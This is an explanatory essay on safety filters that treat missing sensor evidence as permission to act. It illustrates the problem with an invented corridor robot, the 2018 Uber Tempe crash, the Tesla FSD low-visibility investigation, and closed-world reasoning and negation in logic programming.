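# Safety filters that treat missing evidence as permission, and open-world alternatives

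## What a safety filter does and how silence becomes permission

A safety filter, or guard, receives a proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it before it takes effect. Engineers fit such filters to cars, drones and warehouse robots, and more recently to software agents that send messages or alter files. The proposal can come from a person, a conventional controller or a neural network, and the filter sits between that source and the motors or other components that would carry it out. Many filters look for hazards and allow the action if they find none. Such a filter responds to a blind sensor as it would to an empty road, so its builder has to decide how it should treat missing evidence.

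*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review from control engineering, divides the filter's work into monitoring and intervention. A monitor judges whether the proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme alters or replaces the action if it is not. Both rely on a fallback, the action the system takes instead of the proposed one, such as braking, hovering or handing over to a person. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the same three parts and states two conditions for them to guarantee safety. The system must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter must reject every action that fails the monitor's test.

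That test has to account for future failures. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything yet but is already unsafe because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

Unlike an alarm, a filter has authority over the action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm cannot prevent anything unless some component has the power to intervene. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on software agents, separates denial before an action from denial after it, where the action runs and the system withholds the result. Only denial beforehand protects against a deleted file or a completed payment. The fallback is also easy to neglect. According to *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the guardrails around language models typically detect trouble without prescribing what should happen next.

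*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety guard attached to a trained network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. Just before the command reaches the vehicle, the guard reads four kinds of data already available from the network: a list of detected objects, a map of the scene from above, radar returns, and the planned path. Five rules turn these data into limits on the command. The pedestrian rule takes the distance *d* to a person in or about to enter the car's path and computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking rate. If the car is approaching the person faster than that, the throttle limit falls below zero and the car has to brake. The guard then picks the permitted command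 nearest to the network's original, so a command that breaks no limit goes through unchanged.

The procedure uses only its four inputs and does not check the street itself, so a pedestrian who appears in none of them sets no limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would like guards to be conventionally engineered and simpler than the AI they supervise, so that confidence in them is well founded. They accept that this is difficult for systems such as self-driving cars, because the guard must also perceive other vehicles and generally needs AI to do so.

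### Allow unless the detector reports a hazard

The corridor robot is an invented example of a delivery robot that has to cross a corridor where people walk. Its filter tests one hazard condition, "a person is in the corridor", and follows one rule, to cross unless the detector reports a person.

Rules of this form are popular for good reasons. They are simple: engineers add a line for each new hazard and never have to define a safe corridor. Most corridors are empty most of the time, so the rules also rarely interfere, which matters because an overcautious filter can keep a robot from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway, and note that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving. Their ideal is the "least-restrictive" filter, which overrides an action only if it would take the system out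 of the largest set of states where it can still stay safe. Such a filter doesn't depend on the robot's task, so one team can design it while another works on deliveries.

Auditors also like these rules. In the driving guard, they can trace every correction to the rule that triggered it. But this trail covers only interventions, so when the robot crosses because no rule fired, the log may not show whether the detector was working.

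The least-restrictive ideal also depends on the filter having the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, a condition that is easy to lose in practice. Hsu and colleagues assume this for most of their review, as they say most of the safe-control literature does, and treat limited perception separately. Under this assumption, the detector reports no person only when no person is there, so the corridor rule is sound. But a detector that is wrong, badly placed or switched off can miss a person who is there.

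### Six situations behind an empty report

Suppose the filter asks for the people in the corridor and gets an empty list. Any of the following could be the case:

1. The corridor is empty. The detector covered it, the data were good, and nobody was there.
2. A person is in plain view and the detector failed to report them. This is a missed detection, or false negative.
3. The danger is of a kind the filter has no name for. The detector finds people, and an open floor hatch is not a person.
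4. Nobody looked in the right place. Someone is about to step out of a side passage that the camera does not cover.
5. The check crashed, or it ran on invalid data such as a black image.
6. The reading is out of date. The corridor was empty four seconds ago, when the camera took the picture.

Only the empty corridor is safe, and the robot crosses in all six.

A more accurate detector reduces missed detections but does little about the other failures. Unlisted hazards require a different kind of sensing. In the system by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the guard can brake for any solid object that radar finds on the planned path, whether or not the camera system has a class for it. That should catch animals and debris, but probably not the hatch.

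*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) illustrates the problem of unseen areas and outdated readings with a warehouse robot driving down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a quarter-second delay, its braking distance and a margin of 0.2 metres. If a hidden pallet or another obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that its sensors reliably cover, it should not proceed. But a stale map can show the aisle as clear, the instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller may accept the map as valid input. The robot then keeps driving, with every component still running.

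Or calls this a silent failure, and counts authorising an action on insufficient evidence as a failure even if the action turns out to be harmless. This is a better measure of a filter than its accident record, because a robot that crosses a corridor without seeing will usually find it empty, so a dead camera can go unnoticed through many uneventful crossings.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) documents a software example of the crashed check. An automated gate was supposed to block faulty releases of a detection system. Two of its checks were meant to confirm that the detector stayed quiet when it should. Neither ran, because nobody had initialised a database they needed, and the gate recorded both as unavailable. It then counted failures only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and passed the release. In another part of the gate, only six of eight checks ran, and this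 did not affect the verdict either. The run took only 48 seconds because much of the work never happened, and builds kept passing for about two weeks. The fix was to compare the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and to add a third verdict, "unable to determine", that blocks the release. The next build failed at once. This is one engineer's account of one anonymised system, and Jeon states that it does not show how common the problem is. However, the same failure can occur with any rule that only counts reported violations, because such a rule passes when no checks run.

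Engineers call a check fail-open if it lets actions through when it breaks down, and fail-closed if it blocks them. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the term to products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adds the status "unevaluated" for actions on which the filter reached no verdict. Counting these actions as compliant would overstate the system's reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it.

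Jeon's gate failed open although its rules didn't tell it to. Setting a filter to fail closed fixes this only if the system detects the breakdown. It doesn't help with a person the detector missed, the hatch or the side passage, because none of those raises an error. An old reading doesn't raise one either, unless the system checks its age. The *Physical AI* survey describes one such check, which gives each batch of proposed commands an expiry time and withholds an expired batch until it is revalidated.

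### A train timetable and an allergy record

Whether silence means "no" depends on whether the source is complete. Fodor's *Logic Programming Negation* gives the example of a railway timetable that lists a daily train from Stony Brook to New York at 9:10. The timetable has no entry stating that there is no train at 9:14, but passengers can infer this because it lists every train on the route.

This is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not known to be true as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts it with the open-world assumption, under which a statement not known to be true or false stays unknown. In one example, a table of who teaches whom has four entries, covering four teachers and three students. When asked who does not teach student B, an open-world system returns no names because the table holds no negative facts, while a closed-world system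 returns the two teachers who have no entry for B. Answering all such queries in an open world would require listing the eight teacher-student pairs that do not hold, and in realistic databases negative facts generally far outnumber positive ones.

The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of work. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* illustrates this with electrical switches. If everyone agrees that an unmentioned switch is down, people need to report only the ones that are up. But as Reiter points out, leaving negative facts implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain. He thought this presumption was warranted in most applications, and it seems reasonable for airline schedules and parts inventories.

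An empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies, arrived unconscious, or was never asked. A prescribing check that allows penicillin unless the record lists an allergy would allow it in all three cases. Health-record standards therefore provide ways to record why the list is empty. HL7's *List Empty Reasons*, a set of codes for exchanging medical data, includes "nil known", "not asked", "unavailable" and "not started". A clinician may enter "nil known" only after reasonable investigation, and the definition expressly bars a computer from entering it for lack of other information. In England, NICE's *Recording drug allergy status in electronic medical records* requires one of three entries, "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* documents an interface in which an empty reply means "not asked" and "no known allergies"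 has its own code, so a programmer who took an empty reply to mean that the patient has no allergies would be mistaken.

The difference is whether somebody has made the list complete for the question at hand. According to teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin, failing to find an albino peacock does not prove there are none, but failing to find a supplier's recent order in a company database does show there was no order, as long as the order-entry process works. Even the timetable is complete only for some purposes. It works well for passengers but omits freight trains, so someone who wants to walk along the track can't rely on it to know that no train is coming.

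A detector's output is also a list, and the corridor rule assumes that anything missing from it is absent, as a passenger does with a timetable. The alternative is to let the hazard condition be true, false or unknown, and to decide in advance what the robot does when it is unknown. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for business software agents, takes this approach. It tags every required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale, so that an unreachable monitoring system can no longer produce the answer "no outage". For each source, the designer has to decide whether it covers enough for an empty match to count as a "no".

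Language models do not reliably distinguish the two readings, even when told which one applies. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models follow a stated rule about what absence from a record means. Several models answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant list complete and the right answer was "false". In a filter, this error would cause needless stops. Overall scores can hide the problem because a baseline that treats absence the same way regardless of the rule still gets 70% of the answers right.

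### Figures for the corridor robot

Needless stops and collisions both cost something, and weighing them takes numbers. These belong to the invented robot and describe no real product.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Crossings at which a person is present | 1 in 200 |
| People present whom the main detector reports | 95% |
| People present whom the second sensor misses | 10% |
| Empty crossings at which either sensor, taken alone, raises a false alarm | 2% |
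| Cost of a needless stop | 1 unit |
| Cost of a collision | 10,000 units |

The detection rates apply only when the sensors are running, the data is fresh, and the corridor is in view. They describe how often an empty report comes from a missed person rather than an empty corridor. No accuracy figure for the detector measures how often the camera freezes or someone waits in the side passage. The table also doesn't show whether the two sensors tend to miss the same people.

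## How missed hazards were read as safe in two driving systems

A collision alone doesn't show whether the machine's builders treated missing evidence as permission. To find out, a reader of the accident report has to establish what the sensors picked up, what the software's rules did with it, and which of the six situations behind an empty report applied. The remedy depends on the answer. A better camera, for instance, wouldn't protect a pedestrian whom the system detected and then disregarded.

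US authorities have documented two cases in enough detail to examine here. The first is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. The second is an open investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system that began with crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. Neither investigation is about a stand-alone safety filter, but designers of driving software must also decide whether its hazard rules treat missing evidence as permission.

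### Tempe: a pedestrian the car detected

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting. A woman was pushing a bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died, according to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

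The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 110 metres from her. It had eight radars, several cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip.

The trouble began after the software detected an object. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that came with the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

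Two rules left gaps in this scheme. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, although it could predict their path from their speed if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. It never recognised this woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no provision for jaywalkers.

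The car's log shows how the rules played out:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
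| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

She was walking across the road the whole time. But each time the software relabeled her, it lost the earlier positions that would have shown this, and it usually treated her as a stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible.

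The car had time to stop when it first detected her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was still some 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped even then. For about three seconds after first detecting her, the car had enough room to stop, but no rule made the system treat the detection as a hazard.

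Of the six situations, the unlisted danger is the closest match, since the Uber software had no category for someone crossing mid-block. But a people detector would not register the open floor hatch in the corridor at all, whereas the Uber software did detect an object. It lacked information about the object's movement and made the closed-world assumption that the object was stationary.

An open-world rule would have treated the object's path as unknown and slowed the car until further readings established it. But streets are full of objects near the lane that really are stationary, and a car that slowed for each of them would be tiresome to ride in and awkward for other drivers to follow. The assumption that an object was stationary was probably right most of the time. It was dangerous because a change of label restored it even for an object the car had already been tracking for seconds.

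### Action suppression

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take more than the permitted braking. During that second, the system withheld its planned braking while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or while the operator took over.

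After the one-second period, the car would brake, up to the permitted limit, if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, but it would not brake as hard as it could just to soften the impact. In Tempe, the period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the collision was unavoidable, so the alert sounded. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had begun by the time the operator took over.

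Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently without reason. That concern was reasonable, because a car that stops unnecessarily can also cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not link those collisions to false braking.

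The delay probably did not kill the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her, too close to stop. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once under Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the limits let braking force build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later permitted and the same maximum braking, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph, a much less severe impact. The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

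Action suppression also differs from a missing report. The software had already reported a hazard, but a further rule withheld the response until the report had lasted for a second. Looking only at the detector's output would miss this delay, which is why tracing a hazard report all the way to the brakes is useful.

Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which together were close to an independent guard, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritise between competing commands. Although these were real engineering problems, the NTSB found that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

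### The operator and Uber's changes

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not include any of this software in the probable cause. Video from inside the car shows her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for an extended period, then looking up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

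That finding is consistent with the account of the software. The car needed the operator to intervene because of its path-prediction rules, and she failed to do so in time because she was inattentive. The car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, so she could have helped only by watching the road unprompted, which is hard to do in a vehicle that usually drives without help. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that normally works. The list also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

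Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber had removed action suppression, and the car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Braking could also build up four times as fast as before. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's brake commands would take priority, so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on.

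To test the changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than four seconds before that time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, using the crash that prompted many of the revisions. The new version also contained other changes, so the result can't be used to tell how much any single rule contributed.

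Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression. If that held at normal speeds, the delay would seem to have reduced braking time for little benefit. But Uber's test was a slow loop around its own headquarters, which is an easy test and can't show what would have happened at 45 mph.

### Tesla: a monitor for blinded cameras

In Tempe, the rules failed even though the sensors worked. The Tesla investigation concerns sensors that stop working well and a monitor that is supposed to detect this.

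Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the person in the driver's seat must supervise it and remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time it introduced what it calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

A camera facing a low sun can keep producing images, and the monitor is meant to distinguish a washed-out view from an open road. But the monitor is also a detector that can miss things, and when it reports nothing, the driver has little reason to think the system's view is poor.

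The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened with FSD engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal.

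NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary with the same title, gives the findings so far. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers then revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD again detected no degraded state or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

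These failures call for separate treatment. If the monitor never detects the glare, the car runs on invalid data without raising an error, and the vehicle ahead goes undetected. If the alert comes late, the monitor has eventually worked, but the driver, who is the fallback, has no time left to look up, understand the situation and brake. If FSD detects a vehicle and then loses it, the system has had evidence that the vehicle was there. A car that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago and has disappeared into fog is probably still there. NHTSA's summary doesn't explain how FSD treats a vehicle it has lost, so it is unclear whether Tesla's software discards such evidence as Uber's did.

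Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and its concerns covered both the original monitor and the updated one.

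### The investigation since March 2026

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for study. This is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgrade.

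NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several would help in judging any monitor of this kind. NHTSA asks which low-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For those it can recognise, the agency asks how long after an obstruction comes into view the system detects it, and how long until the driver gets an alert. It also asks for counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the monitor's "failsafe", along with the thresholds that trigger each version.

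NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and it requests any studies of the effect on drivers. The change matters because the driver has to take over when the system fails, and a driver who is looking elsewhere could miss an alert that makes no sound.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking linked to poor visibility, and whether missed detections rose as a result. Drivers do complain about unexpected braking, but the agency closed a separate investigation of it on the day of the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Uber accepted a delay in braking to avoid false alarms, but there is no public answer yet on whether Tesla made a similar trade-off.

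Tesla's broader position is that cameras alone are safer than cameras with radar. In messages to Electrek, an outlet openly critical of the company, its chief executive Elon Musk argued that ordinary radar now adds more noise than information. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Tesla has also promoted "direct photon counting", a change in how it processes camera data, as a remedy for glare.

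Musk's argument is about overall safety, while NHTSA is asking more narrowly whether the car can detect when its cameras no longer have a usable view. Both could be right, because a camera-only car might crash less often on average and still drive into fog without detecting that the road is no longer visible. If photon counting works as Tesla describes, glare would blind the cameras less often, but the monitor would still have to detect the remaining cases.

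In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. It may, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what they show.

Tesla was due to reply by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the radar document, the details of individual crashes and the measures against needless braking. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open and NHTSA had announced no recall. The defect therefore remains an allegation, though it is based on a federal agency's review of crash data and on Tesla's own answers.

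### Limits of crash reports

Both cases came to light because cars crashed, and crash records overrepresent failures. The corridor robot's main detector reports 95% of the people present, but it would have missed the person in nearly every recorded collision, because the robot stops when the detector works. Someone who read only those records would think the detector was useless.

The reports also don't give rates. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That is far more than the nine under investigation, but it covers all conditions, and without the distance driven it doesn't show whether the systems are more or less dangerous than human drivers. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the missing data. The agency also counts a crash if FSD was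 engaged at any time during it or in the 15 seconds before, so a crash's inclusion in the count doesn't establish that the software was at fault.

Some accounts give too little detail to classify the incident. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber test car hit a bent bollard sticking out into its lane. The NTSB describes the incident in one sentence and doesn't report what the sensors detected or how the software labelled the bollard. The car may have missed the bollard, detected it but predicted its position wrongly, or relied on a map from before it was bent. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found a similar problem in federal records, where redactions limit what the public can learn about crashes with Tesla's systems engaged.

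Other crashes may be missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a 2026 letter that if a crash is severe enough to destroy the car's data link, Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing. The worst crashes may therefore be among those most likely to be missing. Anyone who calculates a safety record from this data first has to establish whether a car that sent nothing was parked or had crashed.

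## Writing rules that separate "not detected" from "absent"

Most safety rules contain the word "not", as in "cross if a person is not in the corridor". On the stronger reading, there are grounds for concluding that the corridor is empty, while on the weaker one, the filter has only failed to detect anyone. Ordinary program code tends to treat the two alike, because an empty list, a count of zero and a missing database row all pass the same test.

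In the 1970s, logicians working on databases exactly defined the weaker claim, "not detected", and around 1990 logic programming gained separate symbols for "not detected" and "absent". A builder can write a filter in one of the resulting rule languages, or write it in Python or C++ while keeping the distinction in mind.

### The closed-world assumption

Reiter defined the closed-world assumption formally for a database DB of facts and general rules. The system answers questions from the enlarged database

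DB ∪ {¬P(c) : DB does not prove P(c)}

where P is any property, c is any named object, ¬ is the ordinary logical "not" and ∪ joins the two sets.

The definition depends on proof, so looking something up and finding no entry is not enough. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of a travel system that assumes a customer lives in Palo Alto unless it has other information. Even if the customer's record lists no home town, the town may follow from a rule that people live where their employer is located. The corridor robot could make the same mistake. If a door counter has registered one person entering and nobody leaving, somebody is probably still inside, but a filter that checks only the camera's list will miss this.

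Under the closed-world assumption, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic. If the filter can't prove from DB that a person is in the corridor, it concludes that nobody is there and that the robot may cross. Once the detector adds "person in corridor", the filter withdraws both conclusions. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and *Answer Set Programming*, by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, describes it as an inherent feature of the formalisms behind modern rule languages.

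This behaviour is useful because a filter has to withdraw permission when a person appears. But the permission also comes back if the message about the person gets lost. If rules never draw conclusions from missing facts, losing a fact can remove a permission but can't create one, so a dropped message causes at most a needless stop.

The closed-world assumption makes some databases inconsistent. Reiter's smallest example has a single entry, "P(a) or P(b)". The entry proves neither P(a) nor P(b), so the assumption adds both ¬P(a) and ¬P(b), which together contradict the entry. Suppose a pressure mat under two bays of the corridor reports that somebody is standing in bay A or bay B. A closed-world filter concludes that both bays are empty. A theorem prover could detect the contradiction, but a program that checks one bay at a time would clear both.

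Reiter proved that this contradiction cannot arise if the original database is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which contain at most one positive statement each. "If A and B, then C" is a Horn clause because it is equivalent to "not A, or not B, or C". Most detector output and most if-then rules are Horn clauses too. A message of the form "A or B" is not, so it is worth checking the sensor interfaces for such messages before treating "not detected" as "absent". Later versions of the assumption avoid the contradiction by leaving A and B undecided.

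### Negation as failure

The closed-world assumption describes which negative facts hold. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes how a program can derive them, by inferring "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, handles "not" this way.

Clark justified the inference by what he called the completed database, which treats the rules for P as the full list of ways P can come about. A filter might have two rules for detecting people, written here with an arrow that reads "if":

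- person ← camera_report
- person ← lidar_report

Each rule lets the program infer a person from a sensor report. The completed version adds that a person is present only if the camera or the lidar reports one. No engineer would put that in a specification, but any rule in the same program that tests "not person" relies on it. Writing out the completed version is therefore an easy way to review a rule, because it makes the hidden claim explicit and a colleague can reject it.

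Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh compare Reiter's closed-world assumption with Clark's completion. Reiter's assumption can apply to any logical theory, while Clark's completion needs rules of a particular form but is effectively computable. Clark's completion assumes that the rules cover all possible reasons for a statement to be true.

Clark's condition that every possible proof must fail also matters for filters with a time limit. Eiter and colleagues show a Prolog program that reverses a list. Swapping two conditions in one of its rules makes no logical difference, but it causes some queries to run forever or exhaust the computer's resources without a result. If a filter has 20 milliseconds to search for a reason to stop and lets the robot go when the time runs out, it draws a conclusion from an unfinished search, which negation as failure doesn't allow. The search needs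 a separate return value for "unfinished", which the filter should treat as a check that did not run.

### A school bus at a railway crossing

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second kind of negation to logic programming so that programs could deal directly with incomplete information. Their illustration, which they credited to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is a school bus that may cross a railway if no train is approaching. It allows two rules:

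- cross ← not train
- cross ← ¬train

The condition "not train" (negation as failure) holds if the program cannot derive "train", whereas "¬train" (strong negation) holds only if the program can derive that there is no train. In clingo, a popular solver for such programs, the two conditions are `not train` and `-train`, so a reviewer could easily miss the difference.

To find out what a set of rules concludes, the solver computes its answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that the rules reproduce exactly. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, gives the definition, which comes down to four steps:

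1. Guess a set X of statements.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition "not C" where C is in X.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain.
4. Collect the smallest set of statements that satisfies those rules. If it equals X, then X is an answer set.

In the first case, the program has no facts. For the rule with "not train", the guess X = {cross} works. Since "train" is not in X, step 2 keeps the rule and step 3 removes its condition, leaving "cross". Step 4 gives {cross}, which matches the guess. The empty set fails because the same steps again give {cross}. The guess {train} fails because step 2 deletes the rule, so nothing derives "train". So {cross} is the only answer set and the bus crosses. The rule with "¬train" has no "not" to remove. Nothing derives "¬train", so nothing derives "cross". The only answer set is the empty set, and the bus waits.

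If we add the fact "train", the bus waits under both rules. Under the first rule, the guess {train} deletes the rule and leaves only the fact, so step 4 gives {train}, which matches the guess. The guess {train, cross} fails because it also deletes the rule, so nothing derives "cross". Under the second rule, "¬train" still has no support, so {train} is again the only answer set.

If the fact is "¬train" instead, the guess for the first rule is {¬train, cross}. "Train" is not in the guess, so the condition is removed and the program derives both statements. The second rule derives "cross" directly from the fact and has the same answer set, so the bus crosses under either rule.

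| Facts | cross ← not train | cross ← ¬train |
|---|---|---|
| None | {cross}: crosses | { }: waits |
| Train reported | {train}: waits | {train}: waits |
| Clear track reported | {¬train, cross}: crosses | {¬train, cross}: crosses |

The rules differ only when there is no report. A test suite in which the sensor always reports something will therefore pass both.

Advice to real bus drivers follows the stricter rule. Operation Lifesaver (2025), a rail-safety organisation, tells them not to cross unless they can see far enough down the track to be sure no train is coming. Drivers must still look and listen when a crossing's warning signals are silent. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings* gives nearly the same instruction, and advises planning routes that use crossings with a good view.

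Strong negation can also expose contradictions, but the calling code has to handle them. *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, Gomez Alvarez's slides for students, includes a variant of the crossing in which the track is clear, the strict rule allows crossing, and another fact forbids it. The program then derives both "cross" and "¬cross". Under the convention in the slides, the only answer set contains every statement and its negation. That set includes "cross", so a filter that only searches the result for that word would let the bus go. Clingo doesn't display contradictory sets, according to *Answer Set Programming* (Lifschitz, 2019), so there the filter would get no answer set. The calling code should block the action unless it receives a consistent answer set that contains the permission.

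### Local closure

The strict rule has a practical problem, which is that detectors report trains and don't report their absence. If nothing in the program ever derives "¬train", the bus will wait forever. An obvious fix is to add

¬train ← not train

so that silence counts as absence. Gomez Alvarez includes this variant as well. With no facts its answer set is {cross, ¬train}, and the bus crosses blind, as it did under the first rule. The change has arguably made matters worse, because the log now contains "¬train", which looks like the result of a check.

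A better fix limits the conclusion to cases where the sensor would have found a train:

¬train ← track_in_view, sensor_working, not train

If the track is in view, the sensor works and there is no report of a train, we can test the guess {track_in_view, sensor_working, ¬train, cross}. The guess does not contain "train", so the "not" condition drops out of the new rule. The rest of that rule derives "¬train", the strict rule derives "cross", and the result matches the guess. If the fact "sensor_working" is missing, nothing derives "¬train" and the bus waits. If the sensor reports a train, step 2 deletes the new rule and the bus also waits.

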